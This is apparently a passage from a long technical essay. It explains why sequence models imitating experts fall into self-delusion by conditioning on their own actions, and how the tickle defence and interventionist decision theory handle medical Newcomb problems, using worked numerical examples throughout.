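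The corrected method is a form of Thompson sampling in which the agent draws a task θ from the interventional posterior and then acts as the expert would in that task. Ortega and Braun (2013) derive it in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*. They explain that the posterior contains no factor for the agent's past actions because an agent can be surprised by what it observes but not by its own choices. Under suitable conditions, the agent's behaviour converges to the expert's.

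### Which process has to meet the condition

The model in the prize game chooses a box using only the sequence so far and a random draw. Since no hidden variable influences its choice, seeing and doing agree, but in the wrong set of games. They also agree for a learner that observes all the direct causes of an action.

Write P_expert for probabilities in the games the expert played and P_model for probabilities in the games the model plays. Then

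P_model(prize | open 1) = P_model(prize | do(open 1)) = P_expert(prize | do(open 1)) = ½

The first equality holds because the model's choice has no hidden cause. The second holds because the boxes work in the same way in both sets of games, whoever sets the choice. But the model learned from the expert's games, so the number it produces is

P_expert(prize | open 1) = 1

Sequential ignorability must therefore hold for the expert's actions in the process that generated the training data. It holds for the deployed model's own actions whenever the history contains everything the model used to choose them, but that does not correct estimates learned from the expert. In Schulte and Poupart's terms, the expert's policy is not executable for the model because it depends on the location of the prize.

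This also explains why control engineers rarely run into the problem. Ortega and colleagues point out that engineers usually leave the controller out of the probability model. An action then only selects the distribution of the next observation. It has no probability of its own, so nothing can be inferred from it.

The correction also requires knowing the direction of causation. Suppose a conjuror puts the prize into whichever box the player opens. The records would be identical, but opening a box would now determine where the prize is, and the prediction of a certain prize would be correct for the model too. Ortega and colleagues make this point by reversing the arrow between the choice and the location. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove that two automata that influence each other only through their recorded outputs can generate any joint sequence of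 two streams. This implies that such an alternative always exists, so here too the records alone cannot reveal a hidden common cause.

### Words as actions

For a language model, the actions are the words it writes, and the expert is whoever wrote its training text. People often use information that does not appear in the text they write. Someone who names the author of a research paper has usually looked it up, so the name is probably right.

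*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that does not know a paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the text that the model continues. In the training data, a name in that position came from somebody who knew the author, so the model goes on to treat Maxwell as the author. If the model gave "Maxwell" a probability of 5% before drawing it, the guess should still be right 5% of the time, however sure a writer who used the name would have been.

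In an example from Ortega and colleagues, a user writes the first and third words of a dialogue and the model writes the second. To predict the fourth word, the model has to infer the user's intention, θ. The user's words are evidence about θ, but the model's own word is not, so the probability of that word given θ should drop out of the calculation. A standard language model can't drop it because it treats all words alike. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating the same word as a different symbol depending on whether the model or someone else wrote it. This is harder to learn because it increases the number of possible histories. Three yes-or-no symbols have 8 possible histories, but 64 if each symbol can also be either an observation or an intervention.

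A similar problem is called exposure bias. A model trained only on human text eventually makes a mistake, then has to continue a kind of text it has never seen, and makes more mistakes. According to *Scrutinizing the foundations* (2024), this alone does not explain self-delusion. In the prize game, for example, "opened box 1" is a familiar history, and the model predicts what followed it in the expert's games without error. A better predictor could reduce exposure bias but would make the same false prediction about the prize.

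### When conditioning does no harm

The factor P(a | θ) causes no error if θ is already known. If the prize's location appears in the sequence before the choice, the model opens the right box and correctly predicts a prize. Ortega and colleagues note that observations are often rich enough to reveal the task, which limits the error in practice.

A strong hint about what the expert knows reduces the delusion but does not remove it. Suppose a label marks the box with the prize and is right 90% of the time, while the expert always opens the correct box. The model imitates the expert by opening the labelled box in 90% of games and the other box in 10%. It wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time but always predicts a prize. With a label that is right 99% of the time, it wins 98% of the time, so the average error almost disappears. But in the one game in a hundred in which the model opens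 the unlabelled box, it still predicts a prize with certainty and finds a frog 99% of the time. The delusion remains in these rare choices because they are where the expert's action would have been most informative.

The factor also does no harm if the expert's action does not depend on the hidden task, because P(a | θ) then has the same value for every θ and cancels from the posterior. If the records came from people who didn't know where the prize was, half of their games would end with a frog, and the model would predict a prize with probability 1/2.

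Ehrlich and colleagues prove a version of this for their automata, each of which has a hidden internal state. If the two states are independent at the start, an observer who has seen the whole sequence still treats them as independent. One automaton's output is evidence about its own state but not about the other's. In the prize game, the expert's knowledge matches the prize's location from the start, so the two are not independent and the theorem does not apply.

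### New data from the model's own runs

The two sets of games are also the same if the model trains on games it played itself. In the prize game, those games contain as many frogs as prizes, so a model fitted to them predicts a prize with probability 1/2.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 two-way switches. Each turn flips one switch, and the lock opens when all the switches match a secret code. The first ten positions of the code were always the same, and the last five were random. The training data came from experts who knew the whole code, so they always opened the lock. A small transformer (the type of neural network used in current language models) could learn the first ten positions but had to guess the last five. After guessing, it predicted that the lock was open, as it had been at the end of every training sequence.

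Douglas and colleagues then let the model play, marked its unsuccessful games as failures and trained it further on these games. The KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is 0 when they are equal) between the predicted and the true chance that the lock was open fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the extra training mainly corrected its predictions about its own success. The expert data had still been useful, since a model trained only on random play had an accuracy of 0.05%.

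This result seems to contradict a warning by Ortega and colleagues, who say that a language model that learns again from its own text will only confirm its delusions. The two cases differ in where the outcomes come from. The padlock opens or stays shut regardless of the prediction. But when a model writes both the claim that Maxwell is the author and the paragraphs that follow, nothing in the text can contradict the claim. In the prize game, this would be like the model choosing a box and then writing down "prize" itself.

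Ortega and colleagues propose another method, counterfactual teaching, for cases where an expert is available during training. The model predicts the expert's next action and draws its own action from that prediction. The expert, who knows the task, then reveals what they would have done. Training adjusts the model towards the expert's answer, but the sequence continues with the model's action and its real consequences. Suppose a player may open a second box after finding a frog. The model opens box 1, finds the frog, and is told that the expert would now open box 2. Since the model chose box 1 without knowing the task, its choice carries no information about θ in these sequences. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way learns the interventional predictions.

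A fixed set of expert records does not allow this. If the model draws box 2 but the record continues from box 1, the record cannot supply the next observation. Switching to a record that begins with box 2 does not work either, because in that game the prize was in box 2. Even a data set containing every possible sequence would have this flaw. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning to adapt from such records an open problem that would require assumptions about the hidden variable. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), several later methods assume that the expert sees a hidden context that stays fixed throughout each episode, and a newer method lets the hidden variables change over time and lets the expert know only some of them.

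### Asking for a high return

Another way to turn a sequence model into an agent is to condition it on the desired result. The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is trained on sequences that include the return, meaning the total reward the player went on to earn. To use the model, one enters a high return, and the model predicts the actions that would go with it. This can fail even if the recorded actions have no hidden causes.

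Suppose 1,000 people each toss a coin to choose between a safe option that pays 5 and a bet that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. About 50 of them earn 10, all by betting. A sequence model trained on their results and asked for a return of 10 therefore always bets, and earns 1 on average instead of 5. Ortega and colleagues explain that choosing a goal is itself an action. Let θ be whether the bet will win. The bet won for everyone who earned 10, but asking the model for 10 leaves the chance of winning at 0.1.

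Douglas and colleagues identify a related fault involving the player's own later moves. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always win. A first choice of hearts wins half of the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. The records come from players who choose at random, so a first diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, and only a third of the winners began with a diamond. A model asked for a win therefore begins with a diamond a third of the time, although it would then choose the other two diamonds and be certain to win. Its overall chance of winning is ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔.

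In reinforcement learning terms, the model has the right Q-value for the wrong policy. A first diamond is worth 1/4 to somebody who continues at random and 1 to somebody who continues well. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. Retraining the model on its own winning games reduces it. Each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the chance of doing so rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and the chance of winning rises from 2/3 to 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy when the player sees the whole state, the game has a fixed length, the reward is all or nothing, and the starting policy gives every action some chance. The proof does not cover the bet, which has several possible returns. Retraining only on data from the people who earned 10 would never lead the model back to the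 safe option.

They also trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and asked it to win against an opponent who played at random. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 0.71 when it moved first. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, it scored 0.83. Their measure of incoherence fell and then rose, which is consistent with the proof because it guarantees a decline only in the long run.

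### Measurements on language models

Douglas and colleagues left the extension to full-scale language models for later work. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to parts of the argument but don't measure self-delusion directly. A direct test would have a model make a guess, then compare its next predictions with how often such guesses are right, and with its predictions when the same words come from a better-informed writer.

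Self-delusion requires a model that infers hidden states from actions, and small transformers do this. Ehrlich and colleagues trained them to predict the outputs of two interacting automata. From the networks' internal activity, they could reconstruct almost perfectly the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to each automaton's hidden state. When they replaced the part of that activity representing one automaton with values from a different sequence, the networks' predictions moved about 98% of the way to an ideal observer's predictions after the same change. This did not work for every pair of automata they tried.

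Another requirement is that the model does not distinguish its own actions from other people's. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how widely language models spread their predictions for the next word, a quantity called entropy. When trained only to predict text, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had nearly the same entropy on its own text as on text from other models. After further training as an assistant, it had clearly lower entropy on its own text. Five such assistants from different developers all showed this difference, but it was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters.

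So assistant training gives larger models some way to distinguish their own text from other text, which the interventional correction would require. But the correction would remove evidence, which usually makes predictions less certain, whereas these models became more certain. One possible reason is that an assistant's own next words are easier to predict than somebody else's. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the model's claims are true. Asvin G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and did not test models that act over many steps with tools, alternating actions with observations as in the examples above.

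The closest evidence comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), in which language models answered a question, received advice and then gave a final answer. The models tended to stick with their first answer when they could see it, compared with a condition that hid it. The experimenters ruled out simple copying as the explanation, and related the effect to theories in which people use their own choices as a stand-in for the underlying evidence.

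A visible first answer can still be evidence. If a model worked through a long calculation and only the answer remains in its context, the answer reflects the calculation and should affect later predictions. Similarly, the delivery robot's stored probability showed whether the corridor had been open that morning. Dropping the factor for a past action is right only if the history still contains everything that influenced that action.

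## Does self-knowledge remove the correlation in medical Newcomb problems?

The tickle defence applies the result about direct causes to the agent itself. Its supporters defend evidential decision theory against the charge that it gives bad advice in medical Newcomb problems. They argue that a person deciding whether to smoke already knows why smoking appeals to them.

*Egan and Agents* discusses a more everyday version of the problem, from the philosopher Huw Price. A bodily state that comes before a migraine makes people eat chocolate, but chocolate does not cause migraines. Most people would say that a chocolate lover who learns this has no reason to give up chocolate. An agent that knows only the correlation gives it up anyway, because not eating chocolate would be good news, a sign that no migraine is coming. The philosopher David Lewis called this "the ostrich's useless policy of managing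 the news". Price questions whether abstaining would be good news for the person who is choosing.

### The defence step by step

Ellery Eells set out the tickle defence in a 1982 book, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) states it formally. The name comes from a story in which a hidden state gives the agent a tickle in the little finger. An agent that feels the tickle already knows about the hidden state, so it learns nothing more about that state from its act. Few real conditions cause such a tickle, but Eells thought agents always have something just as good, knowledge of their own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a metatickle.

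Let C be the hidden condition, A the act, S the bad outcome and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. The argument has four steps.

1. Beliefs and desires determine what a rational agent does, so the condition can influence the act only through them. Given T, the act is equally likely with and without the condition: P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C).
2. The agent knows its own beliefs and desires, so T has probability 1 for the agent and can drop out: P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
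3. Independence works in both directions, so the act says nothing about the condition: P(C | A) = P(C | not A).
4. The act is linked to the outcome only through the condition, so it says nothing about the outcome either: P(S | A, T) = P(S | T).

The chance of cancer is then the same whether the agent smokes or abstains. Smoking is more pleasant, so the evidential agent smokes, as the causal agent does.

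The fourth step assumes that the act and the outcome are independent once the condition is known, as they are in the smoking example. Philosophers say that a common cause like this forms a conjunctive fork with its two effects. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober later defended the evidential theory without this assumption.

Arif Ahmed's 2014 defence attributes less self-knowledge to agents. He assumes that the bad condition leads to the tempting act only through the desires and beliefs the agent has before deciding, and that the agent knows enough about these for its choice to give it no further evidence about them. The agent therefore sees neither option as evidence about the condition. Ahmed aims to show that the two theories recommend the same act in realistic medical cases, and that these cases therefore can't be counterexamples to either theory.

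Each assumption corresponds to something a learner needs before it can trust records of an action:

| What the defence assumes about the agent | What a learner needs |
|---|---|
| The condition affects the act only through beliefs and desires | The condition is not itself a direct cause of the act |
| The agent knows its beliefs and desires | The learner observes the direct causes of the act |
| The condition does not affect how the agent decides | Anything else that influences the act is unrelated to the condition, like a private die |
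| The agent could still do either thing | Positivity |
| The agent's probabilities describe its own choices | The records come from the process that the learner wants to predict |

If all five hold, the defence succeeds for the same reason that conditioning on the craving made the two values of smoking equal. Each objection to the defence is that one of the five does not hold.

### A leak past the craving

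Suppose that the lesion not only produces the craving but also weakens people's resistance to it. Among people with the craving, 90% of those with the lesion now smoke, compared with 70% of those without it. Of the original 1,000 people, 260 feel the craving, and they divide as follows:

| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 162 | 56 | 0.384 |
| Abstain | 18 | 24 | 0.243 |

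With smoking worth +1 and cancer −10, an agent that knows about its craving now gets an observational value of −2.84 for smoking and −2.43 for abstaining, so it abstains. The interventional values are still −2.62 for smoking and −3.62 for abstaining, because 180 of the 260 have the lesion no matter who smokes. Knowing about the craving weakens the correlation between smoking and cancer, but not enough to change the evidential advice back to smoking.

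A smaller leak would not change the agent's choice here. If 85% of cravers with the lesion smoked and 75% of cravers without it, the chance of cancer would be 0.373 for those who smoked and 0.308 for those who abstained. The difference is an expected loss of 0.65, which is less than smoking is worth, so the agent would smoke. But any leak, however small, can reverse the advice if the outcome is bad enough. With this one, the agent would again abstain if cancer were more than about 15 times as bad as smoking is good.

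How much self-knowledge is "enough" in Ahmed's sense therefore depends on the stakes. He often calculates how confident an agent must be in his assumptions for his conclusions to follow. In the smoking example, suppose the agent is unsure whether the original model is right, with 80% of all cravers smoking, or the lesion weakens resistance, so that 90% of cravers with the lesion smoke and 70% of those without it do. The evidential agent then smokes unless it is more than about 74% confident that the lesion weakens resistance.

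More detailed self-knowledge can sometimes remove the remaining correlation between smoking and cancer. Suppose the lesion makes cravings stronger, so that 90% of cravers with the lesion have a strong craving, compared with half of other cravers. People with a strong craving smoke 95% of the time and people with a weak one 45% of the time, so cravers with the lesion still smoke 90% of the time and other cravers 70%. An agent that notices only that it has a craving still gets the wrong answer. If it also notices how strong the craving is, it gets the right answer, because the chance of cancer is then the same whether or not it smokes: 0.411 with a strong craving and 0.190 with a weak one.

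Self-knowledge can remove the correlation only if the lesion has an effect that the person can notice. If the lesion acts on the muscles of the hand, or on attention during the last second before the person reaches for a packet of cigarettes, introspection will not reveal it.

### Motives that the agent cannot see

Khan lists Lewis and Brian Skyrms among the critics of the defence. One disputed assumption is that an agent has access to a full description of its own beliefs and desires. People often misjudge what they want, and a craving might be one of many desires they don't notice.

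A modest error rate is enough to make an evidential agent abstain when it most wants to smoke. Take the original smoking example, without the leak, and suppose that 10% of people are wrong about whether they have the craving, regardless of their health. What they do still depends on the craving itself. Of the 308 people who believe they have it, 164 have the lesion. The smokers in this group have a 0.350 chance of cancer, and the abstainers 0.186, because people who smoke are more likely to have judged their craving correctly. The evidential agent therefore abstains if it believes it has the craving. If it believes it doesn't, the chances are 0.133 and 0.065, a smaller difference, and it smokes even though it thinks it hardly cares about smoking.

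The example assumes that the craving affects the act without the agent's knowledge. Someone defending Eells can reply that a deliberating agent acts on the desires it believes it has. If the agent calculates using the value it assigns to smoking and acts on the result, the direct cause of the act is its belief about the craving. The agent knows it has that belief, so an unnoticed craving could no longer affect the choice. This reply is plausible for someone who decides slowly with pen and paper, but much less so for someone who reaches for a cigarette during a conversation.

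Evidentialists could also restrict their theory to agents with good self-knowledge. But Sobel (1986) reports in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* that Eells himself wrote that a decision theory should ideally apply to less sophisticated agents too. Causal decision theory gives the right advice even to an agent that knows nothing about its motives, as long as the agent knows that smoking is harmless.

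In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger lets the agent gain full self-knowledge by deliberating instead of assuming it from the start. The agent learns something about itself from each provisional leaning towards an act. Huttegger describes the resulting agreement between the two theories as modest.

Some examples rule out self-knowledge by stipulation. In a puzzle by Eliezer Yudkowsky called Newcomb's Soda, people in a clinical trial drink one of two sodas and then choose an ice cream. One soda creates a strong but entirely subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other does the same for vanilla. Anyone who drank the soda that creates the desire for chocolate receives $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla receives $1,000. The sodas are equally common, and 90% of people choose the flavour that their soda favours.

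| | Chocolate ice cream | Vanilla ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Observational value | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Interventional value | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The participants have no feeling that reveals which soda they drank, so the tickle defence does not apply. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an essay on an internet forum about decision theory, accepts the evidential advice to choose chocolate. With these prizes, conditioning favours chocolate whenever more than 50.05% of people choose the ice cream flavour that matches their soda.

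### A condition that affects how the agent decides

The first step of the defence is that beliefs and desires determine the act. Strictly, they do so only together with a rule for turning them into a decision. Two people with the same craving and the same beliefs about cancer can act differently if one follows evidential decision theory and the other causal decision theory. If the lesion also influenced which theory people find convincing, there would be a path from the lesion to the act that bypassed their beliefs and desires.

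Eells considered this possibility and held, as Khan reports, that an agent will believe that its training, its genetic make-up and whatever else made it rational have far more influence on its way of deciding than the common cause does. That is reasonable for a lesion that makes people like tobacco, but it is a claim about what agents believe about a particular condition, and one can describe a case where they believe otherwise. In the discussion below *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, its author suggests that the sodas might imperceptibly change people's intuitions about decision theory, so that the vanilla soda attracts people to causal reasoning and the chocolate soda to evidential reasoning.

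The numbers in the leak example also fit this situation. Suppose that 90% of cravers with the lesion end up with the rule of smoking if they have the craving, that 70% of cravers without the lesion do too, and that everybody follows their rule. An agent that knows its craving but not its rule is in the position already described, and abstaining has the higher value on the evidential calculation.

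If an agent also knows that its rule is the one that tells cravers to smoke, it belongs to a group of 218 people, 162 of whom have the lesion. Its chance of cancer is 0.384. Self-knowledge again blocks the path, because the agent now knows every direct cause of its act and so the act can give it no further evidence. However, none of the 218 people abstained, so the group has no abstainers to compare the agent with.

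### An agent that is sure what it will do

In Richard Jeffrey's theory, which Sobel takes as the model for all evidential theories, the probability of cancer given abstaining is the probability of abstaining and getting cancer divided by the probability of abstaining. An agent that knows its beliefs, its desires and its rule can work out that it will smoke. The probability of abstaining is then 0, so the quotient is 0/0 and abstaining has no observational value. The agent therefore can't conclude that smoking is better than abstaining.

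This is the positivity problem that also arose for a learner with complete records of a strict rule. It is more awkward for the tickle defence, which requires as much self-knowledge as possible, because each gain in self-knowledge may leave the agent less uncertain about the act.

One reply is that nobody can be completely sure of carrying out a decision. Jeffrey mentions that death or a non-fatal stroke might prevent someone from doing what they had decided. If there is a one in a million chance that an accident stops the agent from smoking, abstaining has a defined value, and this value is right as long as such accidents are no more common among people with the lesion than among others.

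Jeffrey's rule, which he based on the gap between deciding and acting, was to make only ratifiable decisions. An option is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally decided on it, carrying it out is at least as good as doing anything else. Unlike Eells, Jeffrey did not mention common causes. He relied on the agent's ability to anticipate its own choice, and advised agents to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen".

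In the original smoking example, suppose that rare accidents unrelated to health stop some people from doing what they have decided. People who decide to smoke have a 0.283 chance of cancer, and people who decide to abstain have a 0.084 chance, whether or not an accident then stops them.

| | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| After a decision to smoke | −1.83 | −2.83 |
| After a decision to abstain | 0.16 | −0.84 |

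Smoking is ratifiable and abstaining is not, because smoking is better than abstaining whichever the agent has decided to do. The agent doesn't need to know about its craving, because it supposes the decision as given, and the decision is now the only direct cause of the act apart from accidents.

But the correlation has only moved from the act to the decision. Having decided to abstain is still better news than having decided to smoke (−0.84 against −1.83). Jeffrey's rule avoids the problem by comparing acts after a decision and never comparing the decisions with each other. Sobel therefore treats the rule as a revision of the evidential theory, not a defence of it.

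The rule can also fail when the accidents that keep people from acting on their decisions are correlated with the lesion. Jeffrey gave up the rule because of a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, suggested by Bas van Fraassen, in which whatever keeps one prisoner from acting on a decision tends to affect the other in the same way. In a medical version, suppose that 20% of people with the lesion who decide to abstain smoke anyway, compared with 1% of those without it. Smoking after a decision to abstain is then strong evidence of the lesion, and the chance of cancer for someone who does so is 0.329. The value of smoking after that decision falls to −2.29, while abstaining is worth −0.78. Abstaining is now ratifiable as well, so the rule no longer determines which to choose.

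### When removing the correlation is not enough

Sobel argues that even if a rational agent could always deliberate until its act gave no evidence about the hidden condition, the evidential theory would not give the right advice in every case. In most medical Newcomb problems, one act is better whether or not the agent has the hidden condition. For example, smoking is better than abstaining by 1 with or without the lesion, so the agent can have the wrong probability for the lesion and still choose correctly, as long as that probability is the same for both acts.

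In Sobel's example, a cinema visitor would love some popcorn but is almost sure that it has sold out. When there is popcorn, and only then, the word POPCORN flashes on the screen too fast for anybody to notice. The visitor is very suggestible and expects to go for popcorn only if influenced by this signal. Going is therefore excellent evidence that there is popcorn.

Suppose there is popcorn on 20 of 1,000 evenings, and the visitor goes on 19 of those evenings and on one of the other 980. Going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't. Staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. The observational value of going is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, and that of staying is almost 0. The interventional value of going is 0.02 × 10 − 0.98 × 10 = −9.6, and that of staying is −0.04.

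Eells had described a process in which the agent calculates, notices which act it is inclined towards, and recalculates with this information until nothing changes. Here, the first calculation favours going. The visitor takes the resulting inclination to go as a sign that the signal has flashed, and the probability of popcorn rises to about 0.95. Going now gives no further evidence, so the probability of popcorn is the same for both acts, as the defence requires. But that probability is far too high, and going still looks best, at 9 against −1.9 for staying. Sobel concludes that no version of Eells's defence can work in this case.

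The visitor's inclination came from the calculation, but the visitor treated it as if the signal had produced it. An inclination is evidence about a hidden cause only if that cause helped to produce it. A sequence model makes the same kind of mistake when it opens a box at random and then predicts a prize. A gambler can learn something from noticing which machine he feels drawn to, because drink and lights do produce that feeling.

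### The people in the study

An agent's belief that smoking and cancer are correlated usually comes from a study of other people. The forum debate about medical Newcomb problems is largely about whether that correlation applies to the agent, which depends on how those people made their choices.

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* discusses another example from Yudkowsky, in which a gene makes people tend to chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, while chewing protects against the abscesses. In the essay's first version, the people in the study knew nothing about the gene and chewed because they felt like it. An agent that abstains because it has read the study is doing something nobody in the study did, so abstaining is no evidence that it lacks the gene, and the essay concludes that it should chew. In the second version, the people in the study knew as much as the agent and may have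 reasoned the same way. The correlation then holds for reasoners too, and the essay recommends not chewing. It also allows for cases in between, in which some participants had heard rumours about the gene.

The essay also objects that the tickle defence replaces the original problem with an easier one. In the original story, the gene causes people to chew gum. The defence assumes instead that the gene causes an urge to chew gum, so an agent that feels no urge can stop worrying.

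A commenter on the essay replies that the correlation is evidence about how the participants chose. If many had applied a decision theory they held before drinking the soda, they would have chosen their ice cream regardless of the soda, and 90% would not have picked the matching flavour. So most participants must have followed their desires, and an agent that reasons its way to a choice is an exception. The essay's author answers that the soda might also influence the reasoning, which brings the debate back to conditions that affect the decision rule.

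The commenter's point also applies to the smoking example. Suppose that the 1,000 people in the records smoked from craving or habit, and that 100 new people read the study and follow the advice of a single decision theory. They all do the same thing, so their acts don't indicate who has the lesion. Their chance of cancer is the same whether they all smoke or all abstain, and those who abstain miss the pleasure of smoking without lowering their risk. The figures of 0.283 and 0.084 describe the choices in the records, and the agent would be wrong to use them for its own choices.

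Evidentialists can accept all of this. Evidential decision theory tells an agent to condition on everything it knows, including the fact that it is choosing in an unusual way. An agent that takes this into account assigns the same chance of cancer to smoking and abstaining, and so it smokes. The critics object that the agent now needs to know how other people's acts came about, as well as its own motives.

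Some forum participants don't want the evidential theory to agree with the causal one. In the debate *The Smoking Lesion*, one participant insists that anyone who wants to win should not smoke and should take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Another replies that the disposition to smoke is harmless in itself and only correlated with a disposition to get cancer.

### Treating the choice as an intervention

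Another proposal does not require agents to know their own motives. *Conditioning and Intervening* (Glymour and Meek, 1994) argues that much of the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory is misplaced. It distinguishes conditioning on an event, such as smoking, from conditioning on an intervention that brings the event about. An agent can use the evidential formula unchanged if it conditions on its own intervention.

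Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, works this out for a smoking gene. The graph gets an extra node for the agent's intervention, and its only arrow points to smoking. In the running example, the path from the intervention to cancer is

intervention → smoking ← craving ← lesion → cancer

Smoking is a collider on the path between the intervention and the lesion, so the path stays blocked as long as the agent doesn't yet know whether it will smoke. The intervention is therefore no evidence about the lesion. Conditioning on the intervention gives the same chance of cancer for both acts, so the evidential formula gives the interventional values. On this view, evidential and causal decision theorists use the same formula and disagree about whether a choice is an intervention.

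The proposal also handles cases in which agents' knowledge of their own bodies creates the correlation. In an example from Stern, one gene makes people short and inclined to smoke, and another makes people short and prone to lung cancer. A man called Muggsy knows he is short. The graph has the same shape as in the golf example, with height in place of admission, so for Muggsy smoking is evidence against the second gene. He dislikes smoking, but the evidential theory gives him a reason to start. Conditioning on his intervention removes this reason.

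### Can an agent be sure that it is intervening?

The proposal assumes that the agent is justified in seeing its choice as an intervention. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that the agent may not be. If reliable evidence links people's choices to some earlier state, an agent may have no reason to think that it is an exception. Supporters can answer that a choice is genuine only if it is independent of the other factors in the graph, and that rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, an agent should choose as if it were intervening, even if it doubts that it is.

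Elsewhere, Stern argues that agents can reasonably be partly confident that they are intervening, and that a decision theory should cover this case. Suppose that an agent who doesn't know about its craving assigns probability q to intervening and 1 − q to its act coming about as in the records, and that the act gives no evidence about which is true. The difference in the chance of cancer between smoking and abstaining is then (1 − q) × 0.199. With cancer at −10, the evidential formula recommends smoking if q is above about one half and abstaining if it is below, but the agent has little means of estimating q.

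Even an agent that is certain it is intervening can get the wrong answer if it has evidence about an effect of its act. In Stern's medical example, a pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Either smoking or a genetic condition could cause this, and the condition is much more dangerous for the baby. Suppose 100 of 1,000 babies have the condition, and all 100 are underweight. A lottery makes half of the mothers smoke. Among babies without the condition, 40% are underweight if their mothers smoke and none are otherwise. Of the underweight babies, 50 of the 230 whose mothers smoked have the condition, compared with all 50 whose mothers did not. Smoking is therefore evidence that the woman's baby doesn't have the condition, although it can't change the baby's genes. This happens because the baby's weight is a collider, and knowing it opens the path between the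 intervention and the condition.

Philosophers call choices like this exotic, because people rarely know the results of their acts in advance. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends Glymour and Meek's approach to exotic situations, including those with crystal balls and time travellers. He considers only agents that are certain of a single causal model, and says that dividing confidence among several models makes the case considerably more complex.

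That case is a problem even without an oracle. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, develops an objection from Stern with numbers. Suppose that an agent is divided equally between two hypotheses. On the first, the chance that it intervenes to smoke and the chance that it gets cancer are both 0.9. On the second, both are 0.1. Under either hypothesis, the intervention and the cancer are independent. Before the choice, the agent's probability of cancer is 0.5. If it conditions on intervening to smoke, the first hypothesis becomes nine times as likely as the second, and the probability of cancer becomes

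0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the agent conditions on not intervening to smoke, its probability of cancer is 0.18 by the same reasoning. An agent that hates cancer will therefore abstain, even if the agent is certain that smoking is harmless and that its choice is an intervention. The causal graph guarantees independence between objective chances, but an agent that doesn't know the chances can learn about them from its own choice.

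Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, responds with a variant of Lewis's causal decision theory. The agent calculates the value of intervening under each causal hypothesis, then averages these values, weighting each by its current confidence in that hypothesis. The act does not change this confidence. In Schwarz's example, the probability of cancer is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for either act, so the agent smokes.

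The drawback is that the agent no longer uses the evidential formula. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to keep the formula by restricting what counts as a choice. He suggests that a choice is genuine only if the objective chances just beforehand favour no option. Both hypotheses would then give intervening to smoke the same chance, say 0.5, so the choice would give no evidence about which hypothesis is true. Conditioning on it would leave the probability of cancer at 0.5. Similarly, assigning treatments by a lottery with equal probabilities guarantees that the assignment is unrelated to the patient's health. Stern finds the view attractive because it solves the problems together, but he doesn't claim to settle whether it is true. It conflicts with the common belief that upbringing, genes and personality incline people towards some choices before they make them.

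Schwarz rejects interventions for two further reasons. First, there may be none available, because the causes in the graph might completely determine the agent's act. A robot whose program fixes everything it does still faces decisions, and a decision theory should be able to advise it. Second, any interventions that do exist may have nothing to do with the agent's will. For example, random electrical fluctuations in the muscles could make a person smoke independently of the lesion. These are technically interventions, but nobody can choose to have one.

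He concludes that the agent can do without them. In the smoking example, it can treat "I have the lesion" and "I don't have the lesion" as two causal hypotheses and condition on the ordinary act within each. With the lesion, smoking is worth 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −4 and abstaining −5. Without it, they are worth 0.5 and −0.5. Averaging with the agent's present probability of 0.2 for the lesion gives −0.40 for smoking and −1.40 for abstaining, which are the interventional values. This calculation is the back-door formula, with the lesion blocking the path. It also gives the right ranking when the lesion affects smoking other than through the craving, and when the agent does not know what it wants. But the agent has to know that the lesion affects smoking and not the other way round, and Jeffrey had hoped for a decision theory that did not need this kind of causal knowledge.

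## Does self-knowledge remove the correlation in Newcomb's problem itself?

In Newcomb's problem, the common cause is the agent's way of choosing, not a lesion or gene. Self-knowledge can remove the correlation here too, but evidentialists disagree about whether that is good, because the resulting advice is to take both boxes, and agents who follow it usually end up poorer.

### The boxes and the predictor

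An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one contains $1,000, and the opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if they expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise.

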